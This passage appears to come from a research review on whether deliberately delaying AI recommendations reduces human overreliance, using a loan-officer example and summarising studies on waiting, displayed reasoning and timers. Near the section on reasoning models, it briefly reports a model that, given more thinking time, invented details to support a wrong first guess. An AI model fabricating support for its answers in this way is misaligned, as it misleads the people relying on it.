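| Number of waits | 56 | 63 |
| Median length | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 | 7 |
| Share of waiting time spent in other tabs | 35% | 13% |

With the ordinary interface, some people texted a partner, shopped for a gift, answered a manager's questions or browsed lunch menus while they waited. Others stayed and read the agent's notes on its work, reviewed its code, thought of ideas or sat idle. People switched away more in the video task, where the screen showed little more than a spinner until the clip was ready.

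However, the 35% figure is based on which tab people had open, which is only a rough guide to whether they were thinking. One participant stayed on the agent's tab but picked up a phone. Two others left the tab to work on their task elsewhere, for instance to think of a name for the restaurant in their video.

The extra chatbot gave people something relevant to do by listing choices the agent had made on its own and suggesting ideas to explore. While the agent was still working, six participants noticed decisions they didn't want. But people rated the work as more mentally demanding than with the ordinary interface, with a median of 5 out of 7 compared with 2.5. Some of that effort went into interpreting the suggestions, which people don't have to do during an empty wait.

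Other recent studies of work with AI also found idle time and switching:

- *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) labeled screen recordings of 74 programming tasks. Developers who could use AI spent part of their time waiting for it, and the screen was inactive for a somewhat larger share of the time.
- In *ParallelPilot* (2026), developers estimated that 45% of their coding involved several AI sessions at once. They often started another session because they were waiting for the first.
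- Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste*, analyzed nine recordings of students building websites with AI. They suggest using the idle time while the AI works for prompts that encourage reflection.

The students' grades depended partly on original design, but they mentioned originality in only 3.4% of the 440 judgments they voiced about the AI's work. Most of the judgments were quick and general, such as "good" or "cute". Waiting for the result evidently didn't make the students examine it closely.

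All of these people had handed their work to the AI, rather than deciding whether to accept its recommendation, and had little to evaluate until it finished. A loan officer has an application in front of her. Her wait is also likely to be shorter than the 76 seconds in Pu and colleagues' study, leaving less time to do anything else. She may well be more attentive than they were, but she probably has a phone and an inbox, which in some ways makes her more like Gould and colleagues' online workers than their students in the laboratory.

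### Does more time with the advice mean better judgment?

Researchers often measure engagement by time on screen because it is easy to record, but *To Rely or Not to Rely?* shows why it is a weak measure. Bo, Wan and Anderson asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate by eye the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a language model and answered again. The researchers chose the advice at random, so that it was wrong about as often as it was right.

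A comparison group saw ordinary advice with a direct answer. The other groups saw either the same advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the uncertain words highlighted, or advice that led up to the answer without stating it. On the jar questions, for example, the last version left out the final calculation.

The table gives the percentage of wrong choices when a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, any movement toward the advice counts as following it.

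| | Ordinary advice | Reminder to verify | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed unhelpful advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Logic: rejected good advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Jars: followed unhelpful advice | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| Jars: rejected good advice | 9% | 9% | 7% | 33% |

People spent the most time on advice that left out the answer. On the jar questions, the time they spent with this advice, relative to their time on the original question, was nearly twice that of people given ordinary advice. They followed unhelpful advice much less often, but they also rejected good advice far more often. Highlighting also made people take significantly longer. The reminder to verify hardly added any time, yet on the logic questions it was the only variation that significantly improved how well people distinguished good advice from bad. No variation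 significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

People may not have spent the extra time judging the advice. Someone who has to multiply the layers of chickpeas by the number in each layer will take longer, and may give up and keep the original estimate. Long response times can mean that the advice was hard to use or that the person was doing something else, such as reading email. Because Bo and colleagues changed the advice rather than imposing a wait, their results don't show what people would do with extra time on ordinary advice.

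Measuring confidence isn't a good substitute for measuring time. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they had chosen correctly. An officer who feels surer after a pause may just have found more reasons to support a mistaken decision.

### Thinking longer without the right knowledge

Even people who spend the whole wait thinking need to know how to reason about the problem. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) tested this in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* with 1,706 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants received no advice, but the problems had tempting wrong answers, much like a wrong recommendation from an AI.

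One problem describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second because it fits the description. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely. To see who could apply this rule when nothing in the description made the wrong answer tempting, Lawson and colleagues asked about Sally, who owns a car, and whether it is more likely to be green or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers.

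Participants answered 12 simple questions like the one about Sally, two for each of six rules. At least a day later, they answered 12 tempting ones. For the tempting questions, some participants were told to give the first answer that came to mind, some to reflect deeply, and some just to give their best answer. Those told to reflect took longer.

| Instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer fast | 52.2% |
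| Give your best answer | 58.9% |
| Reflect before answering | 61.6% |

Rushing lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, while reflection raised it by only 2.7. Each person had 12 problems, so reflection produced about one more correct answer for every three people. This gain was statistically significant in only one of the main analyses, and not after Lawson and colleagues accounted for the slow group's slightly better knowledge of the rules. If they had compared only the fast and slow groups, they would have found a difference of more than nine points and might have credited most of it to slow thinking.

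Knowledge made a much larger difference. Among people who received no special instruction, those who got both simple questions about a rule right solved 68.5% of the tempting problems that needed it, compared with 26.5% for those who missed both. Some of this gap reflects general ability, since knowing the other rules also predicted success, but knowing the relevant rule predicted it better.

Lawson and colleagues looked for evidence that slowing down helps people who know the rule but not people who don't, and found none. The instruction to reflect helped people who knew the rule no more than it helped the others, and there were only hints that rushing hurt them more. Knowing the rule seems necessary for many of these problems, but giving more time to people who knew it still achieved little, perhaps because people working at their own pace had already taken the time they needed.

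Knowing the rule seemed to help more when people also tended to reflect. This would fit Buçinca and colleagues' tentative result that forcing designs were more helpful to people who enjoy thinking. But part of being reflective may be noticing when a tempting answer is suspicious, and people may not learn to do this from an instruction or a timer.

Paying people to try harder has similar limits. In an experiment by Enke and colleagues in Nairobi, described by Lawson and colleagues, participants could earn the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers. They took much longer, but did about as well as before on five of the six kinds of task. On the sixth, a set of puzzles that need only basic arithmetic, accuracy rose from about 35% to 48%. Extra effort helped most where people already had the skills and had been careless.

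The same distinction may explain why telling doctors to slow down has rarely helped. In a 2014 trial, Norman and colleagues told some residents to diagnose cases quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group was no more accurate, even though the other group was hurrying.

A short wait could give the loan officer time to remember that applicants with irregular income often look riskier on paper than they are. If she doesn't know this, she may spend the wait finding more signs of risk in the application and agree even more firmly with a wrong recommendation.

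### A bare pause and a pause with a question

Some delays come with a question that tells people what to think about, as in many of the false-news experiments that are sometimes cited as evidence for pausing. In Fazio's 2020 experiment, some participants had to explain how they knew that a headline was true or false before they said whether they would share it. Those participants were less willing to share false headlines than people who didn't have to explain. Explaining made them pause, but it also made them think about accuracy, which people scrolling through headlines may not otherwise do. The experiment had no group that waited silently for the same time, so it can't show that the pause itself helped.

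Lawson and colleagues' instruction to reflect also involved more than a pause. Participants had to describe what it meant, say how willing they were to follow it, and recommit to it halfway through. But they weren't told what to look for in a particular problem. Being told to "reflect deeply" gives someone who gets the Linda problem wrong no reason to doubt the description. A more specific prompt might, such as "Can two things together be likelier than one of them?"

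Asking people a question during a delay may be no better than silence. In Pu and colleagues' study, suggestions were most useful when they concerned what the person was already considering, and became tiring when they got too far ahead or came too quickly. If a system has no existing wait, its designer could also ask the question without adding one. In a blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman suggested using the effect of simply interrupting people as a baseline for more elaborate designs to beat, since it estimates how much attention alone can do.

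### Measurements that would settle the question

People's provisional answers during the wait would be the most direct evidence of whether they are thinking. To collect them, researchers could stop the wait at an unpredictable moment in, say, one case out of ten, withhold the AI's advice, and ask for a decision immediately. Asking every ten seconds would make people commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so the study would no longer test a silent wait. Comparison with a separate group that is never interrupted would show whether expecting interruptions changes how people use the time.

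If officers are right in 50% of the cases interrupted after 5 seconds, 65% after 15 seconds and 66% after 30, they are using only the first half of the wait, and the bank could shorten it. If they are right 50% of the time at all three points, they are probably not making progress on the case, and any drop in overreliance must have another cause. Their response time after the interruption would also help show whether they were thinking, because an officer with an answer ready needs only a second or two, while one who has been reading messages has to start from the beginning.

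To test a pause that follows advice, researchers could interrupt some participants early and ask for their final decision while the recommendation is still on screen. If people use the pause to examine the advice, those who get more time should reject more of the wrong recommendations and accept at least as many of the right ones.

Researchers could test whether people treat slowness as a sign about the AI by keeping the wait the same and changing its explanation. One group would read that the AI is still working, and another that every recommendation appears after 30 seconds regardless of the case. If only the first group changes how much it follows the AI, the delay works by changing what people believe about the AI. Another test would show everyone the application for a few seconds, then hide it from some people during the wait. The AI would seem equally slow to everyone, but only some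 could keep reading. If overreliance fell just as much among those who couldn't, the extra reading couldn't be the reason.

Tab records and eye tracking could show whether people left the page, looked at the application or watched the countdown. They would be most informative alongside the provisional answers, because an officer can stare at an income figure for 20 seconds without learning anything from it. Testing people's relevant knowledge briefly beforehand, as Lawson and colleagues did, would show whether those who gain from the wait already know what to look for.

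## Does a slow answer look like a better answer?

If a loan officer thinks a slow recommendation means the AI is being careful, she will be more inclined to accept it, even though the delay was meant to make her doubt the AI.

People often judge quality by effort, a habit psychologists call the effort heuristic. In 2004, Kruger and colleagues asked people to judge two paintings by the same artist. They thought the better one was whichever they were told had taken 18 hours rather than four. A slow AI answer might seem better for the same reason.

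### Slow predictions from colleagues and algorithms

In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found that a slow response usually doesn't make an algorithm's prediction look better. Their seven studies had 1,928 participants, most of whom imagined doing a job such as admissions officer or sales forecaster. In the first four studies, each person rated predictions from either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast. Some predictions came "immediately" and others "after a long pause".

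The table shows how slowness changed the ratings, in standard deviations (Cohen's d_z, as the paper reports it). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Study | People | What the adviser predicted | Slow algorithm | Slow colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 304 | Students' success | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 302 | Product sales | −0.14 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 486 | Product sales | −0.14 | +0.85 |
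| 4a | 100 | Students' success | Not significant | +0.67 |
| 4b | 100 | Employees' absences | Not significant | +0.43 |
| 5 | 236 | Football results | −0.26 | – |
| 7 | 200 | Football results | −0.39 | – |

The penalty for slow algorithms was mostly small. In Study 3, slowness lowered the algorithm's rating from 4.91 to 4.69 on a seven-point scale but raised the colleague's from 3.34 to 4.85. The penalty was larger in the football studies. Study 5 compared separate groups, and the usual calculation for that design gives about 0.4 instead of 0.26.

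In Study 6, 200 people rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague. They averaged 3.90 out of 7 after slow predictions and 3.48 after fast ones. A separate group of 50, who knew nothing about the algorithm's speed, averaged 3.54. Slowness therefore seems to have counted against the algorithm more than speed counted in its favor.

Efendić and colleagues argue that people react differently to slow humans and slow algorithms because they think the task is harder for humans. In Study 3, 81% of people said that predicting sales was difficult for a human, and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. They thought that a slow adviser of either kind had made more effort, but only the human adviser's effort made the prediction seem more accurate. This explains why slowness doesn't help an algorithm, but not why it makes the algorithm seem less accurate, since the algorithm's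 perceived effort was unrelated to its perceived accuracy. Efendić and colleagues speculate that a slow algorithm may look buggy.

Studies 4a and 4b varied the difficulty by telling participants that a prediction was easy, because nine or ten pieces of information were available, or very difficult, because only one or two were. For difficult predictions, participants thought slow advisers were more accurate than fast ones. For easy predictions, they thought slow advisers were less accurate in one study and about as accurate in the other. But even with the difficulty stated, slowness still helped ratings of colleagues more than ratings of algorithms, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. Only about 50 people in each study rated algorithms, too few to establish that people consider a slow algorithm more accurate on a hard task. In a supplementary study, however, people rated an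 algorithm of average expertise as more accurate when it was slow.

Study 7 came closest to measuring real reliance. Participants saw 12 football predictions, each with a response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds, and chose three to bet on, earning £0.05 for each correct one. They picked fast predictions 63.5% of the time, although the researchers had assigned the speeds at random. The preference was stronger among Americans (67.6%) than among British participants (59.3%), who knew the league better. People may therefore rely on speed most when they know little about the subject, which is also when they are least able to check the advice.

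However, participants in these studies read about the response times but didn't experience them. The studies isolate what people infer from a slow response, but don't measure what they might do or feel while waiting.

Each person in Study 5 saw only fast or only slow predictions, so the study is relevant to a delay that applies to every case. The gap between ratings of the fast and slow algorithms grew from 0.44 points on the first prediction to 0.78 on the twelfth, as ratings of the slow algorithm fell. People evidently didn't get used to the slowness within 12 cases, though nobody had told them the delay was deliberate.

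### Slow answers from a chatbot

Tan and colleagues found almost the opposite with a chatbot. In their experiment, described earlier, GPT-4o's first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest of the text followed at the same pace for everyone. During the wait, the screen showed only a pulsing cursor, with no message that the AI was thinking. Each person was assigned one delay for all three tasks and then rated the answers on seven qualities, from 1 to 7.

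People who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the answers significantly more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds (6.09 and 6.11, compared with 5.76). The 9-second group also rated the answers significantly more useful than the 2-second group did (6.44 compared with 6.19), but the 20-second group's usefulness ratings didn't differ significantly from either. The delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trustworthiness, or on whether the answers met expectations.

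These effects are modest. The delay accounts for about 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness, and all the average ratings were high. With seven ratings, a strict correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.7%. The result for thoughtfulness (p = .007) roughly meets that threshold, but the one for usefulness (p = .028) doesn't. Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose typical delay was more than 20% too long. That allowed an extra 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and four seconds in the 20-second group, so the exclusions may not have affected the groups equally.

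The delay didn't significantly affect reported workload. Only 27% of people noticed a delay at 2 seconds, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20.

A slow response can seem careful to some people and faulty to others. Forty-three people thought the AI was using the time to think, including one who assumed it was gathering information and expected a well-written answer. Another 20 suspected a technical problem, most often after long waits and on advice tasks, and one of them wondered whether the internet had cut out. Nineteen people said a good answer made the wait acceptable, but hardly anyone said this after waiting 20 seconds for advice.

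### Why the two results might differ

The length of the delay can't explain the disagreement by itself, because the two studies compared similar delays. Football bettors in Efendić and colleagues' study preferred predictions that took about 2 seconds over those that took about 12, while participants in Tan and colleagues' study rated answers as more thoughtful after 9 seconds than after 2.

A simpler explanation is that participants in the two experiments judged different qualities. A football forecast is right or wrong, while advice to a friend about changing careers can be more or less thoughtful. People can find an answer more thoughtful without being more confident that it is correct. Trustworthiness is the chatbot rating closest to a judgment of a prediction's accuracy, and the delay didn't significantly change it.

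Expected difficulty may also matter. People may think a computer should produce a sales forecast instantly but needs time to weigh a career decision. That would fit Efendić and colleagues' theory, but Tan and colleagues didn't ask how hard people thought the tasks were for the AI. They compared writing tasks with advice tasks and found that the delay affected ratings similarly in both.

Slow answers don't always look good in conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* tested delays of up to 6.5 seconds in conversations with animated or otherwise embodied agents.

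*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that longer delays made the agents seem less competent and made people less willing to talk to them again. Of 54 participants, 31 preferred the agents that answered after 1.5 seconds. People may expect an agent in a live conversation to reply about as fast as a person would, but expect to wait for a written answer.

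Familiarity with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, could also matter. Since 2020, many people have used these models and have had to choose between fast and "thinking" modes. They may have learned that slow answers are better, which is sometimes true. In one test in *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model had to decide whether to accept a result or keep working when no time was left for more work. It chose the best action in 668 of 1,200 cases with thinking on, and in 74 with it off. But nobody has compared people who know reasoning models with people who don't, so this explanation is a guess.

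Even when a model spends longer reasoning, its answer isn't necessarily better. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a model that, given more time on factual questions, sometimes invented details to support its first guess and became more confident in a wrong answer. Models also tend to spend more effort on harder problems, according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025). A long wait for one loan could therefore be a reason to check the recommendation more closely.

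### Watching the answer appear

How an answer appears may matter more than how long it takes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When a question had come up before, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or replayed a stored one, which usually appeared in full in under a second.

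Replayed answers, which appeared all at once, did much worse than answers that appeared gradually. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared at once.

Among answers that appeared gradually, the slower ones did no better, so slowness may not explain this result. When heavy traffic doubled the time an answer took, its chance of winning changed by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. Visitors may have taken the moving text as a sign of work, or found it easier to follow than a sudden block of text, but the votes don't show which explanation is right.

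In 2011, Buell and Norton found a similar pattern on simulated travel and dating sites. People valued the service more when they could watch it search, but when the search was visible, longer waits tended to make them value it less. They called the benefit of visible work the "labor illusion". A loan recommendation that appears after 30 seconds of blank screen may get little of this benefit, because the user sees no work being done. A progress message would show some of that work.

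### When the AI shows its thinking

Many chatbots now show text about what the model is doing while users wait. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Two of the three groups saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds before the suggestion. It described either the chatbot's concern for the user or its reliance on expert knowledge. The chatbot used the same instructions to generate suggestions in every group.

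The expert version scored 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 for no pane. But only one of the four questions behind that score was about trust, and ratings of competence didn't differ significantly. The pane also added both text and a five-second wait, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Some participants did mention the time, and one who saw the caring version trusted that the chatbot was "taking its time to answer me seriously".

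Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, measured how people used an AI's advice. Their 752 participants predicted whether job candidates would be hired, first alone and then with the AI's recommendation. For the last 20 candidates, participants also saw a personality-fit rating that they knew the AI didn't have. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", while the others saw a short or a long version of the AI's reasoning.

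When people had the extra rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time after the spinner, 81.3% after short reasoning and 81.7% after long reasoning. Long reasoning took longer to appear than short reasoning, but agreement was about the same, which suggests that people responded to the reasoning rather than the wait. Every group also had to wait five seconds before submitting each decision, so a short compulsory pause didn't prevent the effect.

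Agreement includes accepting good advice, so this rise doesn't measure overreliance. Chen, Gao and Liang argue that the rise did harm, because the extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points in the spinner group but only 15.0 points in the group that saw long reasoning. Part of that gap may exist because people who saw the reasoning were already more accurate before they got the rating, so they had less room to improve.

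Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, separated right answers from wrong ones. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answer, which was right half the time. Each of five groups had 25 people, who judged eight answers each:

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
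|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. That result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that displayed reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily explain a difference of seven points.

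### What a misleading signal would do to a delay

Quality ratings don't measure overreliance. Tan and colleagues didn't test whether people accepted wrong answers, and Efendić and colleagues didn't test whether slowness changed how well people told right predictions from wrong ones. Ratings can also change without a matching change in behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that displayed the evidence behind a chatbot's claims. The 26 participants reported significantly less trust when using it, but they didn't rely on the chatbot significantly less.

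Still, a simple calculation shows what the signal could do if it did change behavior. Suppose, as in the earlier loan example, that the AI is right 75% of the time and that officers accept 90% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. Thinking during a delay lowers the second figure to 50%. If the delay also makes the AI look careful, officers accept five percentage points more of everything, and if it makes the AI look faulty, five points less:

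| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 90% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Delay that sends no signal | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Delay that suggests care | 95% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Delay that suggests trouble | 85% | 45% | 77.5% |

The unearned confidence cancels half of the reduction in overreliance, but it raises accuracy because most of the advice is right. A bank that judged delays only by overreliance would choose the one that makes its AI seem faulty, and its decisions would be no more accurate than with no delay. In a group of loans where the AI is wrong more often than right, the extra confidence would lower accuracy.

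The wording on the screen may affect how people interpret a delay, although the false "thinking" message in the science task had little effect. Tan and colleagues warn that such cues can be deceptive because users can't check how long the AI really needed, and that novices may be especially likely to trust slow answers too much.

A bank could instead tell officers that the recommendation is ready and will appear in 30 seconds so that they can form their own view first. This would be honest and give officers no reason to think the AI was doing extra work during the delay. Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose testing a similar disclosure with chatbots, telling half the readers that software sets the pace of the text regardless of how much work the model did.

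## How much waiting will users accept?

A loan officer may dislike waiting 30 seconds for a recommendation she knows is ready, especially forty times a day. If she dislikes it enough, she may stop using the tool or find a way around the wait. In the nutrition task, people were only slightly less willing to use the forcing designs than the immediate ones, but they used each design for 13 questions.

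### The 0.1, 1 and 10 second limits

Software designers have long relied on three response-time limits that the usability expert Jakob Nielsen popularized in 1993 and restated in *Time Scales of UX* (2024). A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, as if the user had caused it directly. With a delay of up to 1 second, people notice the wait but keep their train of thought. After about 10 seconds, their attention drifts, and they have to reorient themselves when the computer responds.

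These limits are rules of thumb. Nielsen took some of the numbers from a 1968 paper by Miller. An article in the Web Performance Calendar, a website about page speed, objects that he stated them as facts without supporting research. Another article on the same site reports a study in which the shortest delay people could perceive ranged from 0.034 to 0.137 seconds and averaged 0.065. According to the article, this is compatible with "about" 0.1 seconds, since a delay can be barely perceptible and still feel instantaneous.

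The waits in the science task lasted 10 seconds, which is Nielsen's last limit, and the wait in the nutrition task lasted 30. But Nielsen's reason for the limit is that people find it hard to stay alert when they have nothing to do, and a loan officer has an application to read. A 30-second delay leaves her idle for only five seconds if she needs 25 to read it, but for 22 if she needs eight.

People will often finish a task despite a wait they dislike. *Are we collaborative yet* (2026) examines real-time applications that run over a mixnet, an anonymity network that adds delays. Nearly everyone completed the tasks even when delays averaged 10 seconds, but frustration was markedly higher at 4 seconds than at 1 and kept rising with longer delays. Participants earned £1.40, which, according to the paper, was too little to have kept very frustrated people from quitting. That may be true, but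 a loan officer has a much stronger reason to stay, so a bank can't assume she accepts a delay just because she gets through her queue.

Longer waits don't always frustrate users more. Tan and colleagues found no significant difference in frustration among chatbot users who waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and average frustration was low in every group, at 10 to 17 out of 100.

### Delayed replies from virtual agents

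People seem to lose patience sooner in a spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Katebi and colleagues had 54 people at a university talk to nine characters in virtual reality, including a hotel receptionist and a museum volunteer. A language model generated the replies, which began 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds after the person stopped speaking. Every participant experienced all three delays.

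Characters that took 6.5 seconds to respond seemed less competent than those that took 1.5 seconds, and people were less willing to interact with them again. When nothing filled the silence, the slower characters also made people significantly more uncomfortable. Across the whole experiment, the delay accounted for about 2% of the variation in discomfort, compared with about 7% each for perceived competence and willingness to interact again.

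Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above 4 seconds significantly degrade the experience. People noticed the 4-second delay, but it didn't significantly change any of these three ratings compared with 1.5 seconds. The experiment tested no delays between 4 and 6.5 seconds, so it can't show exactly where the experience starts to get worse.

The researchers also tested characters that filled the silence, either with a thinking gesture and a phrase like "Hmm, let's see..." or with a loading icon and a processing sound. At 4 and 6.5 seconds, the speech and gestures made the reply seem significantly quicker, but they didn't significantly improve ratings of competence, discomfort or willingness to interact again. The icon and sound didn't significantly improve any rating. Still, 35 of the 54 participants ranked the speech and gestures first for future systems, and only seven preferred an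 unfilled silence.

A 4-second limit probably doesn't apply to a written loan recommendation, because the loan officer isn't expecting a spoken reply. Humanlike fillers would be a poor choice here, since they suggest the AI is deliberating. Maslych and colleagues warn that such cues could discourage people from checking an AI's accuracy in medicine and other high-stakes work.

### What a timer changes

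A visible timer can make a wait feel shorter without making it more pleasant. In *Counting the Wait* (Tan and Nov, 2026), 425 people answered 30 questions about pictures of colored shapes, with a wait of 10, 30 or 60 seconds halfway through. During the wait, the screen showed either the seconds elapsed, the seconds remaining or no timer.

The wait felt longer without a timer than with a countdown (4.06 versus 3.70 on a seven-point scale). But people who saw the countdown reported more frustration than people who saw the seconds count up (30.7 versus 24.1 out of 100), and they found the session less pleasant. Tan and Nov suggest that a countdown makes people impatient by keeping their attention on the end of the wait. Neither the display nor the length of the wait significantly affected how well people answered the remaining questions.

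Many people didn't mind the interruption. Of the 383 who remembered the wait and described its influence, about a third said it had none, and a quarter said it helped them get ready for the second half. Another 15% mentioned stress, anxiety or impatience. Twenty-one people were confused about what the system was doing, most often during longer waits without a timer.

However, each person waited only once, after three minutes of timed questions, when a break may have been welcome. A wait before every loan decision could feel very different. Tan and Nov also excluded 165 people who answered fewer than 80% of the questions, and some of them may have given up because of the wait.

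For a loan officer, a timer that counts up may be better than a countdown. Its main drawback is that it doesn't show when the wait will end, but she will soon learn that the wait is always 30 seconds. A countdown might also draw her attention from the application to the clock. The experiment couldn't test this, because its participants had nothing to read while they waited.

### A reason for the wait

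People accept a delay more readily when they understand its purpose, but not every explanation helps. In *Please Continue to Hold*, Egelman, Molnar and colleagues report a 2010 experiment with 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants were paid $0.11 to count how often the word "said" appeared in ten pages of *Ulysses*. Seven of the eight groups had to watch a ten-second progress bar before each new page. Participants could cheat by submitting a number before they reached the end.

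| Message during the wait | Explanation beforehand | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
| No wait after the first page | None | 12.6% |
| Loading | None | 26.4% |
| Security scan | None | 28.7% |
| Security scan | Documents can contain viruses, so the software scans them | 17.5% |
| Adjusting page width | None | 29.5% |
| Adjusting page width | The software fits pages to the screen | 27.0% |
| Adjusting page width | Documents can contain viruses, so the software scans them | 24.0% |
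| Downloading | None | 26.9% |

The wait roughly doubled cheating, except when people knew about a danger and the message showed that the wait protected them from it. Mentioning a security scan without an explanation worked no better than "Loading", although a well-known experiment by Langer and colleagues had suggested that even an empty reason makes people more likely to grant a request.

The benefit of the full explanation is somewhat uncertain. With about 100 people per group, the gap between 17.5% and 26.4% could be due to chance, although the other six groups that had to wait were all higher and averaged 27%. People could also abandon the task without submitting an answer, and Egelman and colleagues had no record of how many did.

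The explanation also didn't make people like the wait. In a follow-up survey, 26% of those who got the full explanation complained about speed, the same share as among those who saw only the security message. In the group without repeated waits, 10% complained.

People who had to wait also went back to earlier pages less often, even though returning to a page involved no delay. They viewed 12 to 16 pages on average, counting repeat visits, compared with 19 in the group without repeated waits. A wait meant to make a loan officer more careful could therefore make her less willing to double-check.

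Users may not wait much longer even when they have a good reason to. In a small experiment, Arnab and Nunez (2006) found that people would wait 5.5 seconds longer on average if they knew about a security operation (*Loading ... A Short Study into Security Delay Frustration*).

The message "Please form your own view first" is probably less persuasive than a warning about viruses, because the officer has to accept that her judgment needs protection. A reason specific to the case, such as the model's low confidence in this recommendation, might work better. In the student experiment, the longer time came with a clear benefit only when people also saw the AI's confidence.

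### Something relevant to do

Giving people something to do during a wait can make it more useful, provided the activity concerns the decision. Chen and Gero had 24 people write short texts using six chatbot designs that were deliberately harder to use. One design required people to draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied. All six increased workload and the time people took, but people also felt more ownership of what they wrote. Chen and Gero found that the added effort could help when it went into the writing, but got in the way when it went into meeting the interface's requirements.

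The extra chatbot in Pu and colleagues' study had a similar trade-off. It kept people from switching to other tabs during a wait, but they found the work more demanding. For a loan officer, the simplest relevant activity is reading the application, so the application should stay visible during the delay.

Designers of ordinary software often try to distract people while they wait. Maslych and colleagues cite research showing that interactive animations divert attention, which makes waits feel shorter and increases satisfaction. This helps during a download, but a loan officer who plays with an animation for 30 seconds learns nothing about the applicant. If a bank chose the display that officers found least annoying, it might pick the one that most undermines the purpose of the delay.

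### Should the interface admit that the wait is deliberate?

There is a case for hiding the intervention, as the processing message did in the nutrition task. People may accept a technical delay as nobody's fault, but an experienced officer could take an openly deliberate pause as an insult and might ignore the application until the time is up.

But a false message can make the AI look more careful than it is. It also omits the reason for the delay, which is to give the officer time to form her own view. She may well realize the message is false. If every recommendation takes exactly 30 seconds, however simple the application, she will probably suspect that the system isn't processing anything. She would then have reason to doubt its other messages, including the confidence it reports.

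Tan and colleagues discuss this as "benevolent deception", in which a designer misleads people for their own good. They say its ethics depend partly on whether a truthful alternative exists and on the long-term effect on trust. For a loan system, a truthful alternative is easy to write. Tan and colleagues also suggest giving users some control over the pace, but if users could skip the wait, those most inclined to follow the AI might be the first to do so.

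There is little evidence on how people react when they are told that a delay is deliberate. Egelman and colleagues' explanation for the wait reduced cheating, but it was a pretext, since people waited the same ten seconds whatever the message said. Their experiment supports giving a believable reason, whether or not it is true. Tan and Nov told participants that the system was processing their responses, so their results also apply to a wait that seemed technical. People may be less patient when they know the delay is deliberate.

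Srinivasan and Thomason's science task offers some support for being open with users. It paused after giving advice and openly asked users to consider the AI's answer, and this still reduced overreliance. Any resistance to the request evidently wasn't strong enough to cancel the benefit.

An open pause may be easiest to justify when it applies only to risky actions. *Pause for a cyber security cause* describes an app that shows a warning and a timer when someone opens an email with a link, and blocks the email until the time is up. The user can see the danger and why this email takes longer to open than others.

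The experiment suggested earlier, which keeps the wait the same and changes only its explanation, could also measure acceptance. Afterward, researchers could tell the truth to the people who saw the false message and see whether they still want to use the system.

### Leaving and working around the wait

The closest field evidence comes from chatbots whose delays were not meant to reduce bias. Chen and colleagues analyzed 324,029 conversations on the French government's comparison site, where busy servers made some answers slower than others of the same length. Each doubling of the time taken by the first exchange lowered the chance that a user asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from roughly 22%. Most of the drop occurred in the slowest fifth of waits. In 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from another dataset, users were also less likely to continue after a slow one.

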